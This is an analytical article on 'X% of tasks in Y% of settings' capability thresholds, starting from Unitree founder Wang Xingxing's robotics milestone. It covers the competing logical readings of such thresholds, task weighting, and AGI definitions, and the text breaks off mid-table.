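# Capability thresholds of the form "X% of tasks in Y% of settings"

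## What does "80% of tasks in 80% of settings" claim, and who uses such thresholds?

Wang Xingxing, founder and chief executive of the Chinese robot maker Unitree Robotics, has proposed a test for general-purpose robots. A robot passes if it can complete about 80% of tasks in about 80% of unfamiliar settings, given only spoken or written instructions. Wang says passing this test would mark the "ChatGPT moment" of embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a physical body. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought language models to a mass public.

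A statement of this form is a joint coverage threshold, which sets a requirement on the share of tasks and the share of settings together. A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and a way to judge the result, such as loading a dishwasher. A setting is the surroundings in which the system attempts the task, such as a particular home, a company network or a software test setup. Thresholds similar to Wang's appear in definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, and in the safety policies of AI developers. What such a threshold requires depends heavily on choices that the sentence leaves open, even though its form looks exact. Wang's own wording has changed several times in little more than a year.

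### From a bottle of water to two percentages

At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2025, Wang described the milestone without a percentage. *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) reports that it would arrive when a humanoid robot could enter an unfamiliar environment and, on its owner's instruction, smoothly hand a bottle of water to one person sitting in a large group. *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports a more general version from the same conference, in which robots perform tasks autonomously in unfamiliar environments.

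Wang gave a number in November, at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai. According to City News Service's *Unitree Founder Defines 'ChatGPT Moment' for Embodied Intelligence*, he wanted a robot to complete about 80% of the tasks that people assign to it in speech or writing, in a real-world setting it does not know. 陈, 张 and colleagues, in *【“近”观进博】王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活*, quote him in Chinese introducing this as a simple idea that might not be accurate. The 80% applied only to tasks, and he had not yet given a percentage for settings.

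The second 80% followed within weeks. On 12 December 2025, 纯钧 (2025), in *宇树科技CEO王兴兴:具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”或在未来一两年到来*, reported a television interview in which Wang described a "double 80%" target, meaning an 80% task success rate in 80% of unfamiliar environments, with the robot working from voice instructions alone. Wang added that there was no need to wait for 100%. The Next Web's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* (2026) dates the double target to the Hongqiao speech, but both reports from that forum give only one figure, so December is probably the right date.

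By the spring of 2026, Wang had settled on 80% for both figures. He used them on 17 March at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference, according to ITBear科技资讯's *王兴兴GTC最新演讲* (2026). A day later, Ning's *China’s Robotics Firms Race Toward Industry ‘ChatGPT Moment’* (2026) gave the threshold in English as 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar scenarios. CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026) gave the same figures in early April. At the end of that month, Wang softened both to "around 80%", according to 东方财富网's *宇树科技王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望在未来两到三年内实现* (2026).

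The speech that drew the most attention abroad came on 20 August 2026, one day after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai. Reporters gave different thresholds. A Reuters story, in RTHK's *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026), quotes Wang as hoping for a robot that enters "an unfamiliar household" and achieves approximately 80% of tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*, also gives only one 80% figure, for an unfamiliar environment or a home. In Chinese, 陈 and 吕 (2026) gave two figures in *宇树科技董事长王兴兴：正在推动物理AI机器人自进化*, published on the day of the speech, as does the transcript in 雷峰网's *王兴兴上市后首次公开演讲* (2026).

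Translation does not explain all of this, because 吴 (2026), *机器人产业最快两三年迎来爆发临界点*, which is in Chinese, also gives a single 80%, for everyday tasks in *any* unfamiliar environment or home. The transcript with two figures was edited, so it cannot establish exactly what Wang said on stage, and he may well have used both versions.

The pair of 80% figures appeared again in October, this time in English too, in China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026). But 财经网's *王兴兴谈具身智能GPT时刻挑战* (2026), which covers a speech of 22 October, specifies about 80% of the *main* tasks. A robot could meet that version while failing at many chores its owner would call minor.

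### What the second figure adds

With only one percentage, "an unfamiliar household" might mean a typical home, an average over many homes, or whichever home the demonstrators happened to pick. The second percentage sets the share of homes in which the robot must perform that well. This makes the test harder than success in *a* new home, since one good house is no longer enough, but easier than success in 吴's *any* home, because the robot may fail at everything in one home out of five. The August reports therefore describe tests of different difficulty.

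In the August speech, as reported by 雷峰网, Wang said that AI models around the world can reach nearly 100% success in a fixed setting after enough data collection and training, but that success drops sharply when the object or surroundings change. Robots often fail in the last few centimetres or millimetres of a movement, when they have almost grasped the object but cannot correct a small error. Wang also described a Unitree project in which a single model handles seven or eight tasks in tidying a meeting room. Unitree collected the data and trained the model mainly in one room. A robot trained this way could succeed at a very large share of tasks, but that would be almost no evidence that it could do them in other settings.

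### The parts of a coverage claim

A small example shows what a tester would have to decide before calling such a threshold met. Suppose the tester takes a robot to five homes it has never seen and has it attempt the same five chores ten times each in every home. The invented numbers below are successes out of ten.

| Task | Home A | Home B | Home C | Home D | Home E | Homes with 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
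| Fetch a glass of water | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Clear the table | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Load the dishwasher | 8 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| Fold the laundry | 9 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Make the bed | 2 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Tasks with 8 or more | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | |

The rows are the tasks and the columns are the settings. Each cell is one task in one setting, so this grid has 25 cells. The tester has to choose both lists, and both choices affect how hard the test is. For example, a list of five chores that involve only rigid objects would have excluded laundry.

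Next the tester needs a pass mark, the success rate the robot must reach in a cell for that cell to count as covered. With a pass mark of eight out of ten, the robot covers sixteen cells, four in each of homes A to D and none in home E. With a pass mark of nine out of ten, the same robot covers only three tasks in home A and two in each of homes B, C and D.

Calling four chores out of five "80% of tasks" also assumes that every chore counts the same. Suppose people ask for a made bed twice as often as any other chore. Bed-making then carries a third of the weight, and the robot's score in home A, where it cannot make the bed, falls from 80% to 67%. Homes can be weighted too. If home E stands for small, cluttered flats, and 40% of the population lives in flats like that, the four good homes represent the other 60%. The task weights form the task distribution, and the home weights form the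 setting distribution.

The tester must then use an aggregation rule to turn the 25 results into one verdict. The crudest rule averages everything. Here the robot succeeded in 174 of 250 attempts, a pooled rate of about 70%. A robot that succeeded in exactly seven of ten attempts in every cell would have almost the same pooled rate without covering any cell. Rules that count covered cells preserve more detail about where the robot succeeds, but "80% of tasks in 80% of settings" can describe two such rules that give different verdicts. The robot in the grid passes if the tester counts home by home, because it covers four of the five chores in four of the five homes. It clearly fails if the tester counts chore by chore, because only fetching water is covered in at least four homes.

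The last issue is the sample. The tester saw only five homes, but the claim is about homes in general, so readers would want to know who picked the five and how. They would also want to know whether ten attempts are enough to tell a robot that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time.

Wang's formula specifies few of these things. It includes the two percentages, the unfamiliarity of the setting and the form of the instructions, but no task list, weights or sample. Its only pass mark is the adverb "smoothly", which appears in some of the Chinese versions. These omissions are understandable in a conference speech, especially since Wang first offered the number as a rough idea. The December wording is a more awkward problem because an 80% task success rate could mean the share of attempts that succeed rather than the share of different tasks the robot can do. One of the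 two 80s would then describe the numbers in the cells, not the count of covered rows.

The same ambiguity affects a rival milestone. Wang He, founder of the Beijing robotics company Galbot, expects the industry's ChatGPT moment by 2028. The Reuters story that RTHK carried defines this as a share of tasks: robots would perform about 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without specialised training. In China Daily's *Humanoid robots close to 'ChatGPT moment'* (2026), Wang He instead describes a 70% to 80% success rate on tasks the model wasn't specifically trained for. An article printed beside 吴's also gives a success rate, and limits it to tasks that humans can do without special learning. The Next Web remarked that two founders giving the same percentages meant either real engineering consensus or a phrase that had become a talking point. The match is weak evidence of consensus if one founder is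 counting tasks and the other is counting successful attempts.

### Where such thresholds occur

Joint coverage thresholds, or similar statements, appear in robotics, definitions of AGI, and AI developers' safety policies. Robotics companies use them as milestones for machines that can work outside factory cells and demonstrations. Definitions of AGI usually require human-level performance on most or all of some range of cognitive or economically useful tasks. Safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, that trigger actions such as stronger security or a delay in release.

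Among these, Wang's 2026 formula is unusual in putting a number on both shares. His November 2025 version and Galbot's milestone each put a number on only one thing and describe the settings with words such as "unfamiliar" and "everyday". AGI definitions tend to be similar. They give a vague share, such as "most tasks", and often omit the conditions under which the system must do those tasks. Safety policies commonly describe a capability in words, such as the ability to give substantial help to someone building a weapon, without putting a number on either share. Testers still have to decide how many tasks, in how many test setups, amount to having that ability.

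### Description, forecast target and trigger

The same sentence can also be used in three ways. As a description, "this robot covers 80% of tasks in 80% of homes" reports a measurement that a reader can check against the grid. As a forecast target, it specifies a future event whose date people can predict. As a trigger, it sets a condition that obliges someone to act once it is met.

Wang uses his formula as a forecast target, which he calls a tipping point for explosive growth in the industry. Reaching it does not require anyone to act. His forecasts have changed repeatedly. In August 2025 he spoke of one to five years, and in November he hoped for a result in the next year or the year after. In April 2026 he forecast two to three years, and in August he gave two to three years at the fastest and five to ten at the slowest. In October, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6, Wang told an industry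 fair in Shanghai that the turning point could come within a year or two, China Daily reported.

Quiroz-Gutierrez took the August 2026 range as a retreat from the year before. That is probably right, but the forecasts are not directly comparable, because the target had grown from handing over a bottle of water to doing most tasks in most new places. The harder target cannot fully explain the change, since Wang gave some of his shortest forecasts in late 2025, just after he adopted the 80% figures. 财经网 reports that he also expects robots to tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or during 2027. This nearer prediction is easy to confuse with the 80% threshold, but tidying rooms covers only one or a few rows of the grid.

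Loose wording does little harm in a forecast, where at worst people argue afterwards about who was right. It does more harm in a trigger, because the company that has to act often decides whether the condition has been met, and it can use any choice left open in the grid to say "not yet". A robot maker that wanted to tie a safety duty to Wang's 80% would need to name the chores, the homes and the pass mark before testing began, and to say who interprets the results and what must happen next.

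## Which different conditions can that one sentence state?

Even if the robot maker names the chores, the homes and the pass mark before testing begins, "80% of tasks in 80% of settings" has at least four readings, because it doesn't specify how the two percentages combine. Two of the readings are counting home by home and counting chore by chore.

### Four readings

Let p(t,s) be the probability that the system succeeds at task t in setting s. We treat this probability as known for now, although a tester can only estimate it from a limited number of attempts. The system covers the cell (t,s) if p(t,s) is at least the pass mark m. Let c(t,s) be 1 if the cell is covered and 0 otherwise. Each task has a weight w(t) and each setting has a weight v(s), and each set of weights adds up to 1.

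Two sums are needed:

- a(s) = Σₜ w(t) c(t,s) is the share of tasks that the system covers in setting s.
- b(t) = Σₛ v(s) c(t,s) is the share of settings in which it covers task t.

X is the required share of tasks and Y is the required share of settings. Both are 0.8 in Wang's formula.

| Reading | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | The average success rate over all cells reaches some level z | Σₜ Σₛ w(t) v(s) p(t,s) ≥ z |
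| Setting-first | In at least Y of the settings, the system covers at least X of the tasks, and the tasks may differ between settings | The settings with a(s) ≥ X have a total weight of at least Y |
| Task-first | At least X of the tasks each work in at least Y of the settings, and the settings may differ between tasks | The tasks with b(t) ≥ Y have a total weight of at least X |
| Common-core | One fixed set of tasks works in every one of a fixed set of settings | Some set A of tasks has weight at least X, some set B of settings has weight at least Y, and c(t,s) = 1 for every t in A and s in B |

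The pooled reading needs only one threshold, but the sentence gives two percentages. If both are 80%, a tester could require an average of 80%, or multiply the two figures and require 64%.

Someone buying a robot for one home would probably want the setting-first reading. If her home is a random draw from the setting distribution, there is at least a four in five chance that the robot can do 80% of the chores there, though she can't tell in advance which ones. The task-first reading is more useful to a company that sells chores one at a time, such as laundry folding, and wants most of them to work for most customers. With a common core, the maker could list the chores on the box and describe the homes where all of them work.

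The common-core reading implies both the setting-first and the task-first readings. Suppose sets A and B exist as the table requires, so the robot covers every chore in A in every home in B. Then a(s) is at least X for every home in B, and these homes have a total weight of at least Y, which satisfies the setting-first condition. Likewise, b(t) is at least Y for every chore in A, and these chores have a total weight of at least X, which satisfies the task-first condition.

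This ambiguity, well known to linguists, arises when a sentence contains two quantifiers, which are expressions of quantity such as "most" or "80% of". *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities* distinguishes direct scope, where the second quantifier depends on the first, from inverse scope, where the first depends on the second. Direct scope makes "80% of tasks in 80% of settings" task-first, since the settings may vary from task to task, and inverse scope makes it setting-first. Word order is a poor guide to what Wang means, because his picture of a robot that enters an unfamiliar household and does most of the tasks there fits the setting-first reading much better.

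Logicians call the structure branching if neither quantifier depends on the other. *Partially-Ordered (Branching) Generalized Quantifiers* (Sher, 1997) builds on an analysis that Jon Barwise published in 1979. One of Barwise's examples says that quite a few boys in one class and most girls in another have all dated each other. This is true only if there is a large enough group of boys and a large enough group of girls such that every boy in the first group has dated every girl in the second. With chores for boys, homes for girls and "covers" for "dated", this is the common-core reading. Barwise also observed that nobody can work out such a sentence one quantifier at a time. Likewise, testers can't tell whether a common core exists from a score for each home and a score for each chore, so they have to search the whole grid for one.

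### A ten-by-ten grid

The five-home example in the previous section passed when scored home by home and failed when scored chore by chore. The gap between the two scores can be much wider in a larger grid. The grid below shows a robot attempting ten chores in ten homes. Assume that the robot always succeeds in cells marked 1 and always fails in cells marked 0, so that the pass mark doesn't affect the results. All chores and all homes count equally.

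| Chore | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | Homes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch water | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Clear the table | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Load the dishwasher | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Fold the laundry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Make the bed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
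| Wipe the counter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Sweep the floor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Water the plants | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Take out the rubbish | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Sort the post | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Chores covered | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 64 |

The robot fails at everything in homes I and J. In each of the other eight homes it fails at two chores, and it fails at every chore in at least one of those eight. It therefore meets the setting-first condition exactly, because it succeeds at eight of the ten chores in eight of the ten homes. If it failed at one more chore in any of homes A to H, it would no longer meet the condition.

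The robot fails the task-first reading, which requires 80% of chores to work in at least eight homes. No chore does, because the best ones work in only seven. This also means that the eight good homes have no common core of chores that work in all of them. The maker could truthfully advertise "80% of tasks in 80% of homes" even though no single task works in 80% of homes.

Swapping the rows and columns also swaps which condition is met. A robot that can't do two of the chores in any home, and fails at each of the other eight in two homes, can meet the task-first condition while doing no more than seven chores in any home. So neither reading implies the other.

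Both robots have a pooled rate of 64%. A third robot that does only the same eight chores in the same eight homes also has a pooled rate of 64%, and it meets all three conditions based on counting covered cells. A fourth robot could reach 64% by doing six or seven chores in every home, with each chore working in six or seven homes, but it would meet none of those three conditions.

### What an average can settle

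Developers often publish just one average, the pooled rate. It equals the share of covered cells when every cell is all success or all failure, as in the grid above.

If the setting-first condition holds at 80/80, settings with at least 80% of the weight each have at least 80% of their tasks covered. These settings contribute at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the average, so an average below 64% rules the condition out.

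In the other direction, an average of 96% or more guarantees the condition. If the condition fails, settings with more than 20% of the weight each have more than 20% of their tasks uncovered, so more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the whole grid is uncovered and the average is below 96%. This is an instance of Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and averages μ can reach k or more in at most a share μ/k of cases. Here the average uncovered share is 4% and k is 20%, so at most 20% of the settings can have 20% or more of their tasks uncovered.

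At 80/80, a system with an average from 64% up to 96% may or may not meet the threshold. For other thresholds, the two bounds are XY and 1 − (1 − X)(1 − Y), which at 90/90 are 81% and 99%. The task-first reading has the same bounds, because swapping tasks and settings doesn't change the arithmetic, so an average can't be used to distinguish the two readings.

The common-core reading has the same lower bound, but a high average does much less to guarantee that it is met. Suppose a robot fails in only five cells of a ten-by-ten grid, no two of them in the same row or column. Its average is 95%, every home gets at least nine working chores, and every chore works in at least nine homes. To find a common core at 80/80, the tester may discard two chores and two homes. Each discard removes at most one failure, so at least one failure remains and there is no common core. In a grid of 100 tasks and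 100 settings, 41 failures placed this way rule out a common core even though the average is 99.59%. No average below 100% guarantees a common core in grids of every size. A condition that so few failures can break is probably not what people mean when they announce an 80/80 milestone, although it is the only reading that would justify a fixed list of chores on the box.

Averages of raw success rates are even less informative. With a pass mark of 80%, a robot could succeed 80% of the time in each covered cell and never in the others, which would reduce the lower bound from 64% to 51.2%. The upper bound rises to 99.2%, because an uncovered cell may still have a success rate just below the pass mark. With this pass mark, a published average would almost never be enough to decide the matter.

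A tester can also average the robot's success rate within each home, then count the homes that reach 80%. This is one way to read Wang's December wording, an 80% success rate in 80% of unfamiliar environments. In the earlier five-home example, the robot averaged 76%, 78%, 74% and 80% in the four good homes and 40% in the fifth. Only one of the five homes reaches 80%, so the robot fails this test, though it passed when the tester counted covered chores.

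### When each setting has its own tasks

All these examples use a crossed design, in which the robot attempts the same tasks in every setting. In a nested design, each setting has its own list of tasks. Tests in homes can easily end up nested, because a dishwasher task is impossible in a flat without a dishwasher. Wang's November version also referred to the tasks that people assign to the robot, which would differ between households.

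In a fully nested design, each task belongs to only one setting, so it isn't useful to ask in what share of settings the system covers that task. The task-first and common-core readings therefore don't apply, but the pooled and setting-first readings still make sense.

Jobs are the best-documented nested case. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated how far large language models could affect work in the United States, using O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Each task belongs to one occupation, so the duty of involving parent volunteers in children's activities appears as two tasks, one for preschool and one for primary school.

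O*NET also lists 2,087 broader activities that occupations can share, but using them for a crossed design is risky because one label can cover rather different tasks. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of "execute sales or other financial transactions", which applies to both gambling cage workers and online merchants. A cage worker cashes cheques for people at a counter, while a merchant can do everything on a computer.

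The study counted a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, judged this from written descriptions, and no model carried out the tasks. In the main estimate, about 80% of workers had an occupation with at least 10% of its tasks exposed, and about 19% had one with at least half exposed. Both figures have the setting-first form, with occupations as the settings, weighted by number of workers.

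*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) is the first paper in the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models. It used Claude to match a million conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to O*NET tasks. A task counted as used if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. In about 36% of occupations, at least a quarter of the tasks counted as used. Physical therapists just reached that level, with use in research and patient education but none in hands-on treatment.

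By January 2026 the figure had risen to 49%, according to the *Economic primitives* edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026). The March edition, *Learning curves*, added a sample from February and again reported about 49%, which is the newest figure of this kind (Anthropic, 2026). The figure is cumulative, so a task seen in any earlier sample stays in the count. Part of the rise from 36% may therefore come from looking at more conversations.

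Such figures measure use, though they are easily mistaken for measurements of ability. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reported that 49% of jobs "can now use AI" in at least a quarter of their tasks, but Anthropic had counted tasks for which people had already used Claude. Use and ability can differ in both directions. People may never ask a model for something it would do well. They also bring Claude tasks and get poor results, and a conversation about a lecture doesn't show that Claude could give one. The person asking also may not work in the occupation to which Claude assigned the conversation.

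By a theoretical measure, language models could help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Anthropic observed Claude being used for 33%. The June 2026 edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) added a survey in which Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates were systematically higher than observed use in the same occupations and lower than theoretical exposure. The respondents were not a representative sample of workers.

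The January edition came closer to measuring ability with effective AI coverage, the share of a worker's day that Claude can perform successfully. It averages success rates within each occupation, much as the December wording would average them within each home. Data entry workers score among the highest, although only two of their nine tasks appear in the data, because one of those two fills most of their day. But Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded, and users chose the tasks. Anthropic warned that observed success would overstate ability if people avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail.

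### One point on a curve

Handa and colleagues plotted the share of occupations that reach each share of tasks, not just a quarter, which gives a coverage curve. In the notation above, the curve's height at X is the total weight of the settings with a(s) ≥ X. It can only stay level or fall as X rises. An 80/80 threshold depends on one point of the curve and is met if the curve is at or above 80% when X is 80%.

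| Source | What makes a task count | Minimum share of tasks | Share of occupations that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | A language model alone halves the time | 50% | 2.3% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | The same, with tasks that need extra software at half weight | 50% | 21.6% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | The same, with those tasks at full weight | 50% | 47.3% |
| Handa and colleagues | 15 conversations from five accounts | 25% | 36% |
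| Handa and colleagues | 15 conversations from five accounts | 50% | 11% |
| Handa and colleagues | 15 conversations from five accounts | 75% | 4% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Use of Claude in any sample so far | 25% | 49% |

The three rows from 2023, all based on human ratings, belong to three different curves because each has its own rule for what counts as exposed. The three rows from Handa and colleagues are points on a single curve, so the same data could support a headline about more than a third of occupations or one about 4%. The 49% figure updates only the first of these points and doesn't show how many occupations now have use in three quarters of their tasks.

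The area under a coverage curve equals the average share of tasks covered, but the average does not determine the curve's shape. In the 2023 ratings that gave half weight to tasks needing extra software, the average exposure score across occupations was about 30%. By Markov's inequality, anywhere from none to about 60% of occupations could have scores of at least 50% with that average. The actual share in the ratings was 21.6%.

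Two of the robots with a pooled rate of 64% have curves that cross. The one in the ten-by-ten table does eight chores in eight homes, so its curve stays at 80% until X reaches 80% and then drops to zero. The other does six or seven chores in every home, so its curve stays at 100% until X reaches 60%, then falls to 40% at 70% and to zero beyond that. Only the first robot meets a threshold of 80% of tasks in 80% of homes, and only the second meets a threshold of 60% of tasks in 90% of homes. A company that chose its two percentages after seeing the results could therefore pick a threshold that only its preferred robot meets.

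## How does the choice and weighting of tasks change the verdict?

People can get the verdict they prefer by choosing the percentages after seeing the results, or by choosing the tasks. The choice of tasks is harder to spot because a headline shows the percentages but not the list of tasks.

Suppose a robot can do seven of the ten tasks on a list, or 70%. One of the seven is "clean the kitchen". The tester replaces that entry with six smaller ones, such as wiping the counter and sweeping the floor, and the robot can do all six. The list now has 15 tasks, of which the robot does 12, so it scores 80% without having changed. If the tester had instead split a failed task into six parts, all of which the robot failed, it would have scored 7 out of 15, or 47%.

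One remedy is to divide the original task's weight equally among its six parts. Each part then counts for one sixtieth of the total, and the score stays at 70%. But this only works if the original ten tasks should have had equal weights, and tasks have no natural size we could use to determine that.

Splitting a task into steps can also change what the test measures. A robot that succeeds at each of six steps 90% of the time, independently, completes the whole sequence only 53% of the time. If the pass mark is an 80% success rate, the robot passes all six steps when they are listed as separate tasks but fails when they are listed as one. A fine-grained list therefore tends to give higher scores than a coarse one, even if the tester divides the original task's weight among the steps.

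### Generality depends on the weights

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, turns this dependence on the task list into theorems. The paper defines AGI by nine axioms, one of which is about breadth:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is a random draw from μ

Here τ is a task, A is the system, B is its budget of computing power and other resources, and Π is its performance, scaled from 0 to 1. The pass mark is θ, the task distribution is μ, and δ is the share of tasks, by weight, that the system may fail. Under the axiom, the tasks the system passes must have a total weight of at least 1 − δ. If δ is 20%, the system must pass at least 80% of tasks by weight.

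Majumdar's tasks include the environment in which the system acts, so each τ corresponds to a cell in the grid, and μ weights tasks and settings together. The axiom therefore needs only one share and can't distinguish the setting-first reading from the task-first one.

Majumdar's relativity theorem is that the same system can count as AGI under one task distribution and not under another. Majumdar proves this by picking one task the system does well and one it does badly, then putting all the weight on one or the other. The proof clearly works for the breadth axiom, though nobody would test general ability with a single task. It is less convincing for some of the other axioms. The transfer axiom, for example, requires that earlier experience improved the system's performance, which one high score can't establish.

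Requiring a system to cover 80% of tasks under every possible weighting is the same as requiring it to cover all of them. Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score over all weightings equals its score on its worst task. The average is a linear function of the weights, so it is lowest when the worst task has all the weight. If each task counts only as covered or not covered, the lowest possible coverage is zero for a system that fails any task and 100% for a system that fails none.

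Majumdar concludes that no definition of AGI based on average performance can be independent of the task distribution. This is slightly overstated, because "reaches the pass mark on every task on the list" is such a definition, though it is extremely demanding and a single impossible task would make it impossible to meet. A tester can also set an intermediate requirement, such as 80% coverage under each of three or four named weightings. Majumdar's framework allows this, since it lets a claim cover a limited class of distributions instead of a single one.

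### How much weight has to move?

Majumdar also claims that broad competence is fragile, because "arbitrarily small" shifts in the task distribution can break at least one core axiom, but the theorem behind this claim doesn't support it. If competence were that fragile, an 80% claim would be nearly worthless, since the mix of tasks people want done is always changing a little.

The theorem measures a shift by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the weights that two distributions assign to the same set of tasks. Moving five points of weight from some tasks to others is a shift of five points. Majumdar proves that if the system fails at least one task, then for any η greater than δ, some shift of at most η makes the breadth axiom fail. With δ at 20%, the proof needs a shift of more than 20 points, which is far from arbitrarily small.

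The exact figure is easy to derive. Let F be the weight of the tasks that the system fails, so that the axiom holds if F is at most δ. By the definition of the distance, a shift of size d can raise the weight of the failed tasks by at most d. The axiom is therefore safe as long as F + d is at most δ, which means that d is at most δ − F. A larger shift can break it, if the weight comes from tasks that the system covers and goes to one that it fails. The critical amount is

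δ − F = (1 − F) − (1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the margin above the threshold, which is the share of tasks that the system covers minus the share it has to cover. Reversing the verdict requires moving at least that much weight, and moving any more can be enough.

A system that covers 95% of tasks against a requirement of 80% has a margin of 15 points, so no shift of 15 points or less can make it fail. Majumdar's theorem overestimates the shift needed to make this system fail, putting it at more than 20 points, and the corollary greatly underestimates it. The corollary is right only for a system that meets the requirement with no margin. A lemma in the paper's appendix gives the more careful statement that a small shift can add a similarly small weight to the failures.

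Two of Majumdar's other results need the same correction. A guarantee of robustness fails only if some disturbance hurts performance on tasks whose total weight exceeds δ, not whenever the affected tasks have any weight at all, as Majumdar claims. Majumdar also claims that no finite sample of tasks can settle whether a system is AGI under every possible distribution. To prove this, Majumdar compares a distribution that the system passes with one that adds a failed task weighing more than δ. But if that task weighs just over 20%, a tester who draws 30 tasks at random will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Sampling is seriously unreliable only when the true share of failed tasks is close to δ.

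The margin is a guarantee against the worst shift of a given size, and most shifts change coverage less. Splitting the kitchen task raised the weight of cleaning the kitchen from 10% of the list to 40%, a shift of 30 points. Coverage changed by only ten points because much of that weight came from other tasks the robot could already do.

Joint coverage thresholds are more sensitive to small changes in weight. The robot from the previous section that does the same eight of ten chores in eight of ten homes meets 80/80 on every reading that counts covered cells, but it has no margin in any of those homes. If the tester moves one percentage point of weight from a chore it can do to one it can't, its share falls to 79% in all eight, and no homes qualify on the setting-first reading. If the same point moved from sweeping to laundry, the robot in the ten-by-ten table would also fail, but it would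 lose only two homes because its failures differ from home to home.

### Is there a neutral set of weights?

If the verdict depends on the weights, it would help to have weights that don't reflect anybody's interests. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed some in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they give simpler environments more weight:

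Υ(A) = Σₑ 2^(−K(e)) V(A, e)

V(A, e) is the expected reward of system A in environment e. K(e) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that needs a program ten bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

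This puts nearly all the weight on very simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the rest.

The choice of reference machine is a bigger problem. Switching machines changes K by at most a constant, which Legg and Hutter regard as a strength of the measure. But K is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can multiply that weight by about a million.

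*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much the weighting of tasks can change an agent's score. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that by construction gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, which sets the weight of each environment. They describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a different reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to zero, while the best possible score is close to one. They also prove that for any computable strategy, including doing nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores close to the highest possible.

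This result is stronger than Majumdar's because every environment keeps some weight. A rule against leaving out tasks would therefore not stop someone from rigging the test.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines in these proofs are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily universal machines can simulate each other, but his approach needed a stable distribution over machines, which does not exist. Requiring a short translation to and from some standard machine would limit the bias, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

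Even if everyone agreed on a machine, it would give the wrong weights for most practical purposes. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares AIXI with Google's self-driving system. AIXI would be a dangerous driver because it starts without any knowledge of our particular world, but Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. The weights used to judge a self-driving car should therefore come from real roads. Similarly, anyone setting a coverage threshold should choose weights that suit its purpose and state what they are.

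### Four ways to weight the same work

Weighting cognitive domains in a definition of AGI involves this choice. For paid work, the usual options are to count tasks equally or weight them by how often people request them, how long they take or how much they are worth. The invented figures below describe a month's work at a small firm.

| Task | Requests | Hours per request | Total hours | Pay per hour | Total value |
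|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a routine email | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | $20 | $600 |
| Translate a page | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | $30 | $900 |
| Format a report | 30 | 1 | 30 | $30 | $900 |
| Make a product video | 4 | 20 | 80 | $20 | $1,600 |
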